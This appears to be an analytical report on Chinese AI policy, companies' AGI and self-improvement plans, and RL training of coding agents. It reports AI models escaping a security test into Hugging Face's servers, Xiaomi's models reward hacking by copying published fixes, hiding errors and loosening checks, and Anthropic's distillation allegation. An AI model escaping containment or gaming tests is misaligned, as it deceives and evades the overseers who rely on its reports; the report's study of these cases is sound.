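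Most scientists have to influence policy less directly. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the people whose public arguments help inspire and frame policy. The essay examines the views of three of them, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. State media can help such people reach more officials. In January 2026, for example, the People's Daily published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

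Business leaders can use the Two Sessions to try to influence AI policy. In March 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, warned the political advisory body about "hacker agents". Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of another security company, warned that AI with superhuman abilities and wide permissions could escape human control. Both wanted more use of AI in cyber defence, which their companies sell. Business influence may grow, because the Five-Year Plan promises companies a larger role in major national decisions on science and technology.

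### Speeches, articles and guidance after the plan

Officials and state publications said more about the dangers of advanced AI later in 2026, in texts of very different standing.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Kind | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 15th Five-Year Plan | National plan | Guides government at every level; not binding on companies |
| July | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Leader's speech | None in law, but officials take direction from it |
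| September | Security minister's article | Article in a regulator's magazine | None in law; indicates a ministry's priorities |
| September | AI Safety Governance Framework, new edition | Guidance from the CAC | Voluntary for companies |
| November | *Qiushi* article | Article in a Party journal | None |

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The industry minister had used similar words in March. Xi also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security in AI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) interprets this as a jab at American export controls on chips. He said AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump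 Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, soon applied the speech to a real case. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) discusses the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong compares OpenAI's models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary calls on leading companies to develop AI prudently and on governments to regulate it faster, but rejects any refusal to develop it. It also criticizes a rival by blaming the incident partly on America's market-led policy.

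The practical effect of Xi's speech was unclear. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference thought the speech could lead to more technical research on safety or to tighter regulation of the industry. The contributor also asked whether possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models would reflect worries about safety or about leaks of Chinese know-how.

In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described the danger in much more political terms. Writing in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages, he warned that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that his article covered deepfakes, foreign intelligence gathering and AI that finds flaws in software. Chen named two American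 models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new cyber threats. He called for more Party control of AI, partly to compete militarily with the United States, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

The CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to the Western debate about losing control of AI. Its 2025 edition described sudden leaps in intelligence that could let an AI system acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The new edition, published the day after Chen's article, adds that AI is increasingly able to act on people's behalf and to deceive, according to Mint. The framework lists risks for companies to consider but does not require them to stop any line of research.

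### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

In mid-November, the journal *Qiushi* went further than its website had in July. It published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). In English, the term usually means a rapid series of improvements in which AI builds better AI. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst", in which case the article would be warning about fast progress, whether or not AI caused it.

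Reactions to the article depend on how much authority readers give the journal. Sheehan calls its language on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs notes that the article does not call for slowing down, and that others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. *Qiushi* publishes speeches by Xi, which restate policy, and articles by officials and scholars. A scholar's article may show only which arguments the Party allows in print.

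Another Party journal, *Hongqi Wengao*, had published almost the opposite argument in June. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that AI extends human labour and intelligence but has no consciousness or moral responsibility of its own. Yang wanted readers to stop treating AI as something like a person and warned that confusion on this point could lead to strategic misjudgement. The two articles suggest that the Party allows both views in its theoretical press and has adopted neither as official doctrine.

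### The US–China dialogue up to the Shenzhen summit

Chen's article appeared shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI safety. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing saw the talks in terms of rivalry. He thought China would not trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. Infobae published the New York Times article in Spanish.

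Xi and Trump then discussed AI at their summit in the United States in late September. By September 26 the two governments had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The summit also produced a small dispute over terminology. American officials had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it respected "the U.S. formulation". The ministry's spokesperson kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. Because the American term now covers AI in general, the ministry's polite reply does not show whether China wants to build AI far beyond human ability.

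The leaders met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs points out. The guardrails are therefore a political promise that neither side has spelled out, and Trump's summit speech gives some reason to expect them to be modest.

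### Whether officials want self-improving AI faster or slower

None of these texts or agreements tells developers to speed up or slow down work on AI that improves itself. The Five-Year Plan comes closest to encouraging such work. Its goals include more efficient model training and faster scientific research with AI, and a lab could cite either to justify having AI help build its successor. But the plan's list of fields for joint innovation with AI, like the one in AI Plus, does not include AI research itself.

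The CAC's framework and the *Qiushi* article describe dangers that self-improvement could make worse, but neither sets a limit on it. Bloomberg notes that Chen's article does not mention the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI, published around the same time, to slow frontier development.

Mint plausibly attributes this to a belief among Chinese officials and engineers that they are behind. Researchers in China told the newspaper that their models trail American ones by months or more, and some regard an existential threat as distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, official views could change as Chinese models catch up.

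## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai: companies that name general AI as their goal

Some Chinese company leaders have committed themselves to AGI much more openly than the government has. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) as exceptions in an industry that discusses AGI less than American companies do. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie has also made AGI a priority, telling his staff in July 2026 that research toward it would come before short-term sales. All three have companies to promote, so their statements need to be compared with what their companies spend and build.

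### DeepSeek

Liang's best-known statement of his aim is "Our destination is AGI". ChinaTalk quotes it in a staged debate from early 2025, in which a believer and a sceptic argue over whether China is racing to build AGI. Qian reports that DeepSeek had bet internally on three paths: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. Mathematics and code are attractive because software can check whether a program runs or an answer is right, which lets a model practise without a person marking its work.

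Liang gave a much fuller account to investors in May 2026, when DeepSeek was raising money from outsiders for the first time. A transcript of his remarks, more than 34,000 Chinese characters long, spread online on July 22. DeepSeek did not respond when the financial news outlet Yicai asked it to confirm the transcript (刘, 2026, *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*), but an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content and the May date, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026).

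*梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (郑, 2026) instead places the meeting around the start of a second funding round in July. May is more likely, because *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in May.

In the transcript, Liang describes progress towards AGI as a staircase. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) lists the steps in this order:

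1. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Liang called this the step for 2025.
2. Agents, the step for 2026.
3. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work, as an employee does. Today's models need someone to supply the full context for each task.
4. Models that develop their own next versions.
5. Embodied AI, which could do housework or care for old people.

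The fourth step is a form of RSI. Liang called it the "singularity" but expects it to be gradual, according to HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼？*. He also thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, but said this would still not be AGI.

The staircase gives the three earlier bets very different weights. Liang promised that DeepSeek's V4 and later models would handle images and other media natively, but he now treats multimodality as a component that does not determine how intelligent a model can become. He also ruled out any major effort on video generation, 3D generation or world models, so Qian's description of DeepSeek as a company focused on multimodality no longer fits. Coding remains a priority, and etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek梁文鋒：將長期投入AGI，商業收益最大化非現時目標* (2026) reports that Liang ranked coding agents among the most important directions in AI and put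 general agents ahead of specialised ones for finance or medicine.

Liang told the investors that consumer apps and business sales were by-products of the work on AGI, sesame seeds compared with the watermelons still to come. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. The two figures would be consistent if the servers lasted five years, which is six times ten months. He called this a "reasonable profit", though it is larger than that phrase suggests. He said that giving away DeepSeek's open models does not reduce its income, because outside companies that run them cannot match its costs. He also acknowledged that DeepSeek has to survive as a company and that business customers matter.

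Much of DeepSeek's known conduct fits its stated aim. When users arrived in large numbers in early 2025, the company made little effort to keep them or earn money from them. Liang said that staff have no performance targets and that he wants at least half of their time left free for their own research. He called a stable team the company's only core interest, and employees received share options in the funding round.

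DeepSeek's first funding round raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), of which Liang reportedly contributed about 20 billion. Tencent put in about 10 billion and companies linked to the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. A national AI fund contributed about 980 million yuan, which gives the state an indirect interest in DeepSeek. That sum would buy less than 0.3 percent of the company at the valuation of about $52 billion given in The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

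DeepSeek's obvious weakness is computing power. Liang said the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100 chips, most of them only a month or two old, and was buying as many more as it could at a reasonable price. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou province has more than twice as much computing power. Liang believes larger models work better and told investors that only a lack of resources had kept DeepSeek from training them. He plans to build large computing clusters.

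Liang said the founding team never set out to list on the stock market, but by July DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027, according to 郑. It had also started a second funding round at a valuation of about $71 billion before the new money. HK01 reports suspicions in China that investors spread the transcript to promote that round.

Still, the May presentation was an unusual sales pitch, because Liang told prospective shareholders that full commercialization was very far off and that AI companies should limit their own profits. One Chinese investor told Liu that his firm had not invested because DeepSeek would not explain how it would make money or how investors could later sell their stakes.

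### Alibaba

In early 2025, Wu said that Alibaba's "ultimate goal is to achieve AGI", according to ChinaTalk. He described AGI as AI able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. He argued that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry.

The argument establishes how much work AGI might do, but provides little evidence about who would be paid for it. If several companies offered AGI, competition could push its price far below the wages it replaced. Liang told his investors that model companies could not expect to take most of the profits from AI.

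Wu has also described how AI might pass beyond what people can teach it. In Qian's account, Wu argues that even the largest collection of text and images contains only what people have already expressed, so a model that keeps training on it will eventually run out of new things to learn. AI used in factories, vehicles and other physical settings would meet situations that nobody had written down, and the results of its actions would become new training data. With enough of this feedback, Wu thinks, AI could build its own training infrastructure, improve its data pipelines and upgrade its model designs, moving further beyond its original training with each cycle.

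The weak point in this argument is the assumption that, because existing data is limited, new data must come from the physical world. A model can also generate new data by writing and running programs, or by attempting tasks in simulated offices and websites. Z.ai has built its plans around data generated in these ways.

Alongside its AGI goal, Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $52.4 billion) over three years on cloud computing and AI hardware. This is more than its total capital spending from 2015 to 2024, and DeepSeek's first funding round would cover less than five months of it. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that it comes to only $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024.

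The budget is as large as Wu's statements imply, but it does little to confirm that AGI is his motive. Alibaba rents out computing power, so the same data centres would make sense even if AGI never arrived, as long as customers used more AI. Its products are similarly ambiguous. Alibaba has released RynnBrain, a "brain" for robots that fits Wu's theory about physical data, but it has also built agents into its shopping and other consumer services and put AI into smart glasses. It has also invested in Moonshot and Z.ai, so it would profit if either got ahead.

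Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the United States may have more computing power overall, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

### Z.ai

Tang was talking about AGI well before his company listed its shares. By early 2025 he had described its work as AGI research into superintelligence and "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions when it is far more capable than people.

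He made it the company's main priority in an internal letter on July 11, 2026, announcing what he called the "Touch High" plan. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet LatePost, lists its four technical priorities. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* explains what Tang meant by each:

- **Long tasks:** models that manage large engineering projects as well as answer questions.
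- **Autonomous agents:** "digital employees" that debate with each other, review code and allocate resources.
- **Full self-training:** AI systems that create new knowledge by playing against each other.
- **Safety governance:** constraints that become stronger as the models become more capable.

"Anything short of the summit is failure," Tang wrote. He also named mechanistic interpretability as a major direction for safety research.

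Two months later, on September 13, Z.ai announced funding for the third priority. It said that about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising would support its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That sum, about $3 billion, also covers the ordinary development of the next models, so 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) overstates the commitment when it describes the whole 60 percent as money for RSI.

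Z.ai's announcement did describe the plan as an RSI loop. The company intends to train each new GLM model in environments that the previous one built. The loop has three parts:

- Models would produce training data by playing against themselves, checking results and reviewing one another's work.
- Agents would turn real-world tasks into exercises, try them, and write the programs that mark the answers.
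- Models would improve the software that trains and runs them.

The data process still includes human spot checks, so "fully self-training" is more of a goal than an accurate description.

On September 17, Tang wrote about the third part in more cautious terms than the slogan's. An agent based on a GLM model had done most of the work of speeding up the company's own computing system, roughly tripling its output in two weeks. Tang said that Z.ai was still far from RSI but that the smallest version of the loop already existed. Engineers still set the goals, designed the feedback and reviewed every high-risk change. According to Yicai, he argued that RSI can lead to better models because each task an agent completes, with its built-in checks, can become training material for the agent's successor.

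Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November 2026 Tang was calling RSI a critical pathway to AGI. He argued that systems able to improve their own development could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight. This warning is consistent with his July letter, which made safety one of the four priorities. It is also relevant to his own plan, because when models write both the exercises and the marking programs, a marking mistake can pass unnoticed into the next model.

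Z.ai has done more than Alibaba to connect its spending with self-improvement. However, the $3 billion is a plan, and the CNA and 凤凰网 reports on the fundraising give no separate figure for safety. The company runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which shows that it can operate at a large scale. But such a system mainly serves paying users, and Tang's plan was supposed to put research ahead of them.

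While raising money, Liang told investors that Z.ai's release of open models felt forced and that DeepSeek released its own out of conviction.

### Tencent and MiniMax

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now leads AI research at Tencent, spoke at the same January conference as Lin. The conference, called AGI-Next, was hosted by Z.ai and Tsinghua University. Yao focused more on what held Chinese researchers back than on announcing a goal. He said China had many talented people who could quickly reproduce an approach once someone had proved it possible, but too few who would take a large risk on an unproven one. He said people avoided problems such as continual learning and long-term memory because nobody knew whether they could be solved.

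Continual learning is the next step in Liang's plan, but he and Yao disagree about the main obstacle. Liang told investors that the gap with the United States was almost entirely due to resources, and that having fewer chips meant researchers ran fewer experiments and so gained less experience. Yao also worried about chips, especially the lithography machines needed to make them, but thought that the reluctance to take risks might matter more. If DeepSeek solves continual learning with its modest supply of chips, Yao's worry about risk-taking will look exaggerated, but if it fails, outsiders will find it hard to tell which of them was right.

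Tencent's investment in DeepSeek suggests a cautious interest in AGI. As one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors, Tencent would share in any success without having to take on the same research risk itself.

It is harder to tell whether MiniMax is pursuing AGI. Its chief executive, Yan Junjie, has compared the pursuit of AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of 1934–35, and says that AGI must be multimodal. But Qian finds that its Chinese peers widely regard it as a purely commercial company with no AGI ambition. When MiniMax announced in February 2026 that AI was writing most of its new code, it did not mention recursive self-improvement and referred only briefly to being near "infinite agent scaling", which sounds more like a promise to customers than a research goal. Its researchers later gave an article on the M2.7 model a bolder title, "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution".

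### The case for practical use

Other prominent figures think AGI is the wrong priority for China. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on China's AI development strategy, argues that bringing AI to everyone matters more than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China wants AI to solve practical problems of development, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

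Ren's contrast is too simple, as Wu's reason for wanting AGI is very practical. Ren also has a commercial interest, because Huawei sells AI chips and equipment to industry and so gains from wide adoption. But Huawei also gains from the pursuit of AGI, since Liang said that it had set aside production capacity of about 16,000 chips for DeepSeek.

By early 2025, Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, had said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. Large enough improvements in models would weaken his objection but not Gong's, because Gong could accept that AGI was possible and still want hospitals and small firms to benefit from AI first.

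### Whether the talk of AGI is for investors

Company leaders have a reason to exaggerate when they are raising money. Qian raises this objection about Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, who described a self-improving loop involving robots in an interview just before the company went public. Later statements raise the same suspicion, because Liang spoke during a funding round and Tang wrote about the smallest RSI loop four days after Z.ai announced its fundraising.

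A promise of self-training was not enough to win over investors. On September 14, the day after Z.ai's announcement, Yicai reported sharp falls in the shares of Hong Kong's two leading AI model companies, apparently Z.ai and MiniMax. Its headline linked the falls to new fundraising and to signs that foreign AI companies might slow down. The falls don't prove that Tang was sincere.

Qian replies that people without shares to sell have reached similar views. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Bo, who directs Tsinghua University's AI institute. CNA reports that researchers from Tsinghua, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and ByteDance published a road map for RSI in September.

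Chinese officials mostly want applications, so AGI is not the easiest pitch for scientists seeking funding. Their interest in AGI is therefore probably genuine. Their emphasis on robots is weaker evidence of their own views, because the government has made embodied AI a priority and researchers may be adapting their ideas to the money available.

Statements made before investors became enthusiastic about AGI are more convincing. In early 2024 Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, called believers in AGI "delusional". A year later he said that DeepSeek had almost made him believe in it. DeepSeek still had no outside investors when ChinaTalk quoted Liang's remark about the company's destination, and Liang was complaining that venture capitalists wanted quick returns.

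## Models built for coding and agent work

In reports and launch posts from July 2025 to October 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all put coding or agent work at or near the top. Engineers have to explain in a technical report how they built a particular model, while a founder can describe AGI in general terms. How a company trained its model is better evidence of its priorities than the test scores it reports, because companies choose which results to include.

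### What each developer emphasises

Moonshot committed early to agent work. Its July 2025 report on the K2 model, *Kimi K2* (2025), is subtitled "Open Agentic Intelligence". K2's training included artificially generated examples of agent work and a stage in which the model acted in real and simulated environments. When Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product brand, launched K3 a year later, it listed long-horizon coding first, ahead of knowledge work and reasoning. Long-horizon work takes an agent many steps, sometimes over hours. Of the 35 test results in the launch post, 20 are for coding or agent tasks and only three are for reasoning and knowledge.

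Moonshot acknowledges that because K3 trained mainly on long, difficult tasks, it may make unexpected decisions for users when their instructions are unclear. The company advises customers who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions. Under the May 2026 opinions on agents, developers should set such limits, but Moonshot leaves much of that work to K3's customers.

In February 2026, Z.ai presented *GLM-5* as a move from "vibe coding", where a person prompts a model to write code, to "agentic engineering", where agents plan the work, write the code and revise it themselves. To prepare for this, Z.ai collected about 10 million problem reports paired with the corresponding code changes, well before the final stage of training. It has since released newer versions, including GLM-5.2, which Moonshot compared with K3.

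DeepSeek prioritized efficiency in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), largely to support long tasks. During these tasks, an agent's context, the text a model can take into account at once, fills up with files, commands and test results. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10 percent as much memory to store the context. V4 also keeps all of its reasoning while working with tools, whereas the previous model discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message.

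V4 was still better at programming contests than at agent work. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had a contest rating of 3206, slightly above the 3168 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model completes tasks through the command line, V4 scored 67.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so they don't test whether a model can navigate a large software project.

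Xiaomi gives the clearest figures. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding made up 68 percent of the tasks in the main training run, design 13 percent, general tool use 12 percent, cybersecurity 4 percent, and following a long context 3 percent.

The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Kuaishou, a short-video company, built specifically for coding agents. Other developers build on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. For example, Xiaomi used MiMo-V2.6 to train a small Qwen-based model, then published that model with training environments and software so that outside researchers could run similar experiments.

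### How a model learns from a failing test

Most of these developers rely on reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, receives a reward, and the training software adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A typical coding task takes six steps:

1. Engineers find a bug report in a public software project, along with the code change that fixed the bug.
2. They rebuild the project as it was before the fix, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm.
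3. They choose two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail before the fix and pass after it. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both times and show whether a change has broken something else.
4. The model receives the bug report and the old code, but not the fix. It reads files, edits them and runs commands.
5. The software runs the tests. If they all pass, the attempt earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0.
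6. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task, and the training software compares their rewards.

Z.ai built more than 10,000 of these environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. For tasks with a known fix, Xiaomi reran its tests eight times to remove any whose results changed by chance.

The comparison in step 6 uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi all use in some form. The simplest version, which Z.ai uses for agent tasks, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward:

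advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The training software makes the model's choices in the two successful attempts more likely and its choices in the six failures less likely. The two successes add up to +1.5 and the six failures to −1.5, so the advantages sum to zero.

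| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. When all eight attempts at a task pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Xiaomi filters out these groups, so its engineers need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

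The standard version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so +0.75 becomes about +1.73 and −0.25 becomes about −0.58. The division gives relatively more weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Z.ai keeps the division when training GLM-5 on mathematics and other reasoning problems but leaves it out for agent tasks.

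Xiaomi ran this process on a large scale, with 1,568 tasks per training step and 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts averaging more than 100,000 tokens. The RL stage cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. These figures exclude the cost of the earlier training on 30 trillion tokens. During the RL stage, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

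### When passing the tests is not enough

A model can pass the tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Xiaomi's engineers found attempts in which the model looked up the published fix instead of writing its own. When asked to repair pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, it installed a newer release and read the corrected code. In another case it downloaded the latest version of Matplotlib, a charting library, for the same purpose.

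Xiaomi responded by cutting off network access and deleting later versions of the code from each project's history. It also built an agent to search the environments for remaining leaks, and kept fixing leaks until the agent found no more. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of attempts, a figure that excludes any cheating the auditors missed.

A solution can pass its tests without cheating and still be poor. When Xiaomi judged solutions by tests alone, its models increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and added unnecessary code that might help them pass. For most coding tasks, the company therefore has another AI model compare all the attempts at each task and rank those that passed.

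In the earlier example, suppose the grader gives the better of the two successful attempts a quality factor of 1 and the other a factor of 0.5. The better attempt keeps its advantage of 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.75 to 0.375. Xiaomi's method then scales both up until they again add up to 1.5, which gives 1.0 and 0.5. Xiaomi limits this scaling to avoid extreme values. The failures stay at −0.25, and the model learns more from the cleaner solution.

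If the grader instead finds that one of the two successes copied a published fix, it resets that attempt's reward to 0. With only one success left, the mean falls to 0.125. The remaining success's advantage rises to +0.875, and the copied attempt gets −0.125, the same as any other failure.

Grading used 12.7 percent of the computation in Pro's RL stage. Checking code takes less computation than checking most other work, but doing it well still takes a good deal.

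### Merging specialist models

To build V4, DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO for each. It then combines more than ten of them into one model through distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of others. The final model writes its own answers and learns to choose each token more as the relevant specialist would.

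Kuaishou uses the same approach for five specialities, including web development and work in a terminal. Moonshot trained nine specialist models for K3, covering different subjects and levels of effort, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the company's technical report. Xiaomi instead mixed its tasks in a single training run. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general conversation, and finally used distillation from earlier versions to recover skills the model had lost during training.

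These methods reflect different levels of commitment to coding. Kuaishou built its whole model around coding, and coding tasks made up about two-thirds of Xiaomi's main run. DeepSeek treats coding and agent work as two of several specialities, although the need for long agent sessions also influenced its model's basic design.

### Moonshot's parallel agents

An agent working alone has to finish one step before it starts the next. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot introduced Agent Swarm, a system in which the model divides a task into smaller problems and has sub-agents work on them at the same time. To compare 50 companies, for example, it could assign each company to a separate sub-agent and then combine the findings.

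Moonshot trains the orchestrator in its agent system through what it calls Parallel Agent Reinforcement Learning. According to AlternativeTo's *Chinese AI model Kimi k2.5 launches with parallel agent swarm*, the orchestrator assigns subtasks to specialised agents, and staged rewards encourage it to run work in parallel. If the reward depended only on the final answer, an orchestrator that could already finish a job step by step would get the same reward for doing so and might never learn to divide the job.

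AlternativeTo reports that the system can run up to 100 sub-agents and use tools up to 1,500 times on one job. It is reportedly up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. A speed-up far below 100 times is unsurprising because some parts of a job depend on others. If one-fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, even 100 perfectly coordinated agents can finish only about 4.8 times as fast. Finishing sooner does not necessarily save money, because the customer still pays for what every sub-agent reads and writes.

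Moonshot continued to use the technique with K3. In one example from the launch post, more than 20 sub-agents worked at once to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events. Dividing work this way suits research that splits into independent parts, but is harder to apply to a program in which one change affects many files.

### Why coding and agents came first

Xiaomi's technical reason for favouring coding is the same as DeepSeek's, which is that code can be checked automatically. Other kinds of work take more preparation. To train the model on office tasks, Xiaomi had to build imitation business software, fill it with realistic files and write yes-or-no criteria for each task. For website design, it needed a model to judge which pages looked better.

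Ease of checking can't fully explain Xiaomi's mix of training tasks, which probably also reflects how the company expected people to use the model. Cybersecurity tasks made up only 4 percent of the mix, yet they are also easy to check, because the model has to make a program crash in a specified way at a specified place. They aren't scarce either, since a public collection supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs.

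Commercial demand is a likely influence. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the model, notes that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of computing power. The pause shows that there was demand for the product, but not how much Moonshot earns or where its customers live.

Chinese developers also want their models to work in American coding tools. Xiaomi tested MiMo-V2.6 in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two of the scaffolds it had kept out of training. (A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.) The model's average score across three such scaffolds rose from about 50 to 66 percent during training. A model that works well in a familiar tool is easier to sell to programmers abroad because they can switch to it without changing how they work.

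Chinese developers also have an advantage at home because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A Chinese firm that follows Anthropic's rules has to get a coding agent from another supplier.

Low prices matter less than they did when DeepSeek released R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), a comparison of the R1 and K3 launches, finds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a cheap substitute for rival models. K3 costs $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

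Its price structure still favours coding agents. An agent resends much of the same material to the model at every step, and Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for input it has already stored. The company says that more than 90 percent of input in coding work qualifies for this rate. A hypothetical session with 10 million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $7.20 if 90 percent of the input qualified, compared with $31.50 if all of it were new.

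Companies can also benefit from their own coding models before selling them. Moonshot, for example, used an early version of K3 for most of the team's work on speeding up low-level chip software.

### Anthropic's distillation allegation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

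| Company | Alleged exchanges | Abilities allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding; using and coordinating tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer-use agents; computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against set criteria; politically safe versions of sensitive questions |

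It is normal for a company to distill its own models, as DeepSeek does with its specialist models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude, citing breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) described the allegation as one of violating "corporate law", a phrase that does not appear in Anthropic's post.

According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through services that resell access to it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

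A developer could have used the exchanges to train a model to imitate Claude's answers, to get new tasks for RL, or to have Claude grade a model's work, as Xiaomi does with a model of its own. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and also asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers.

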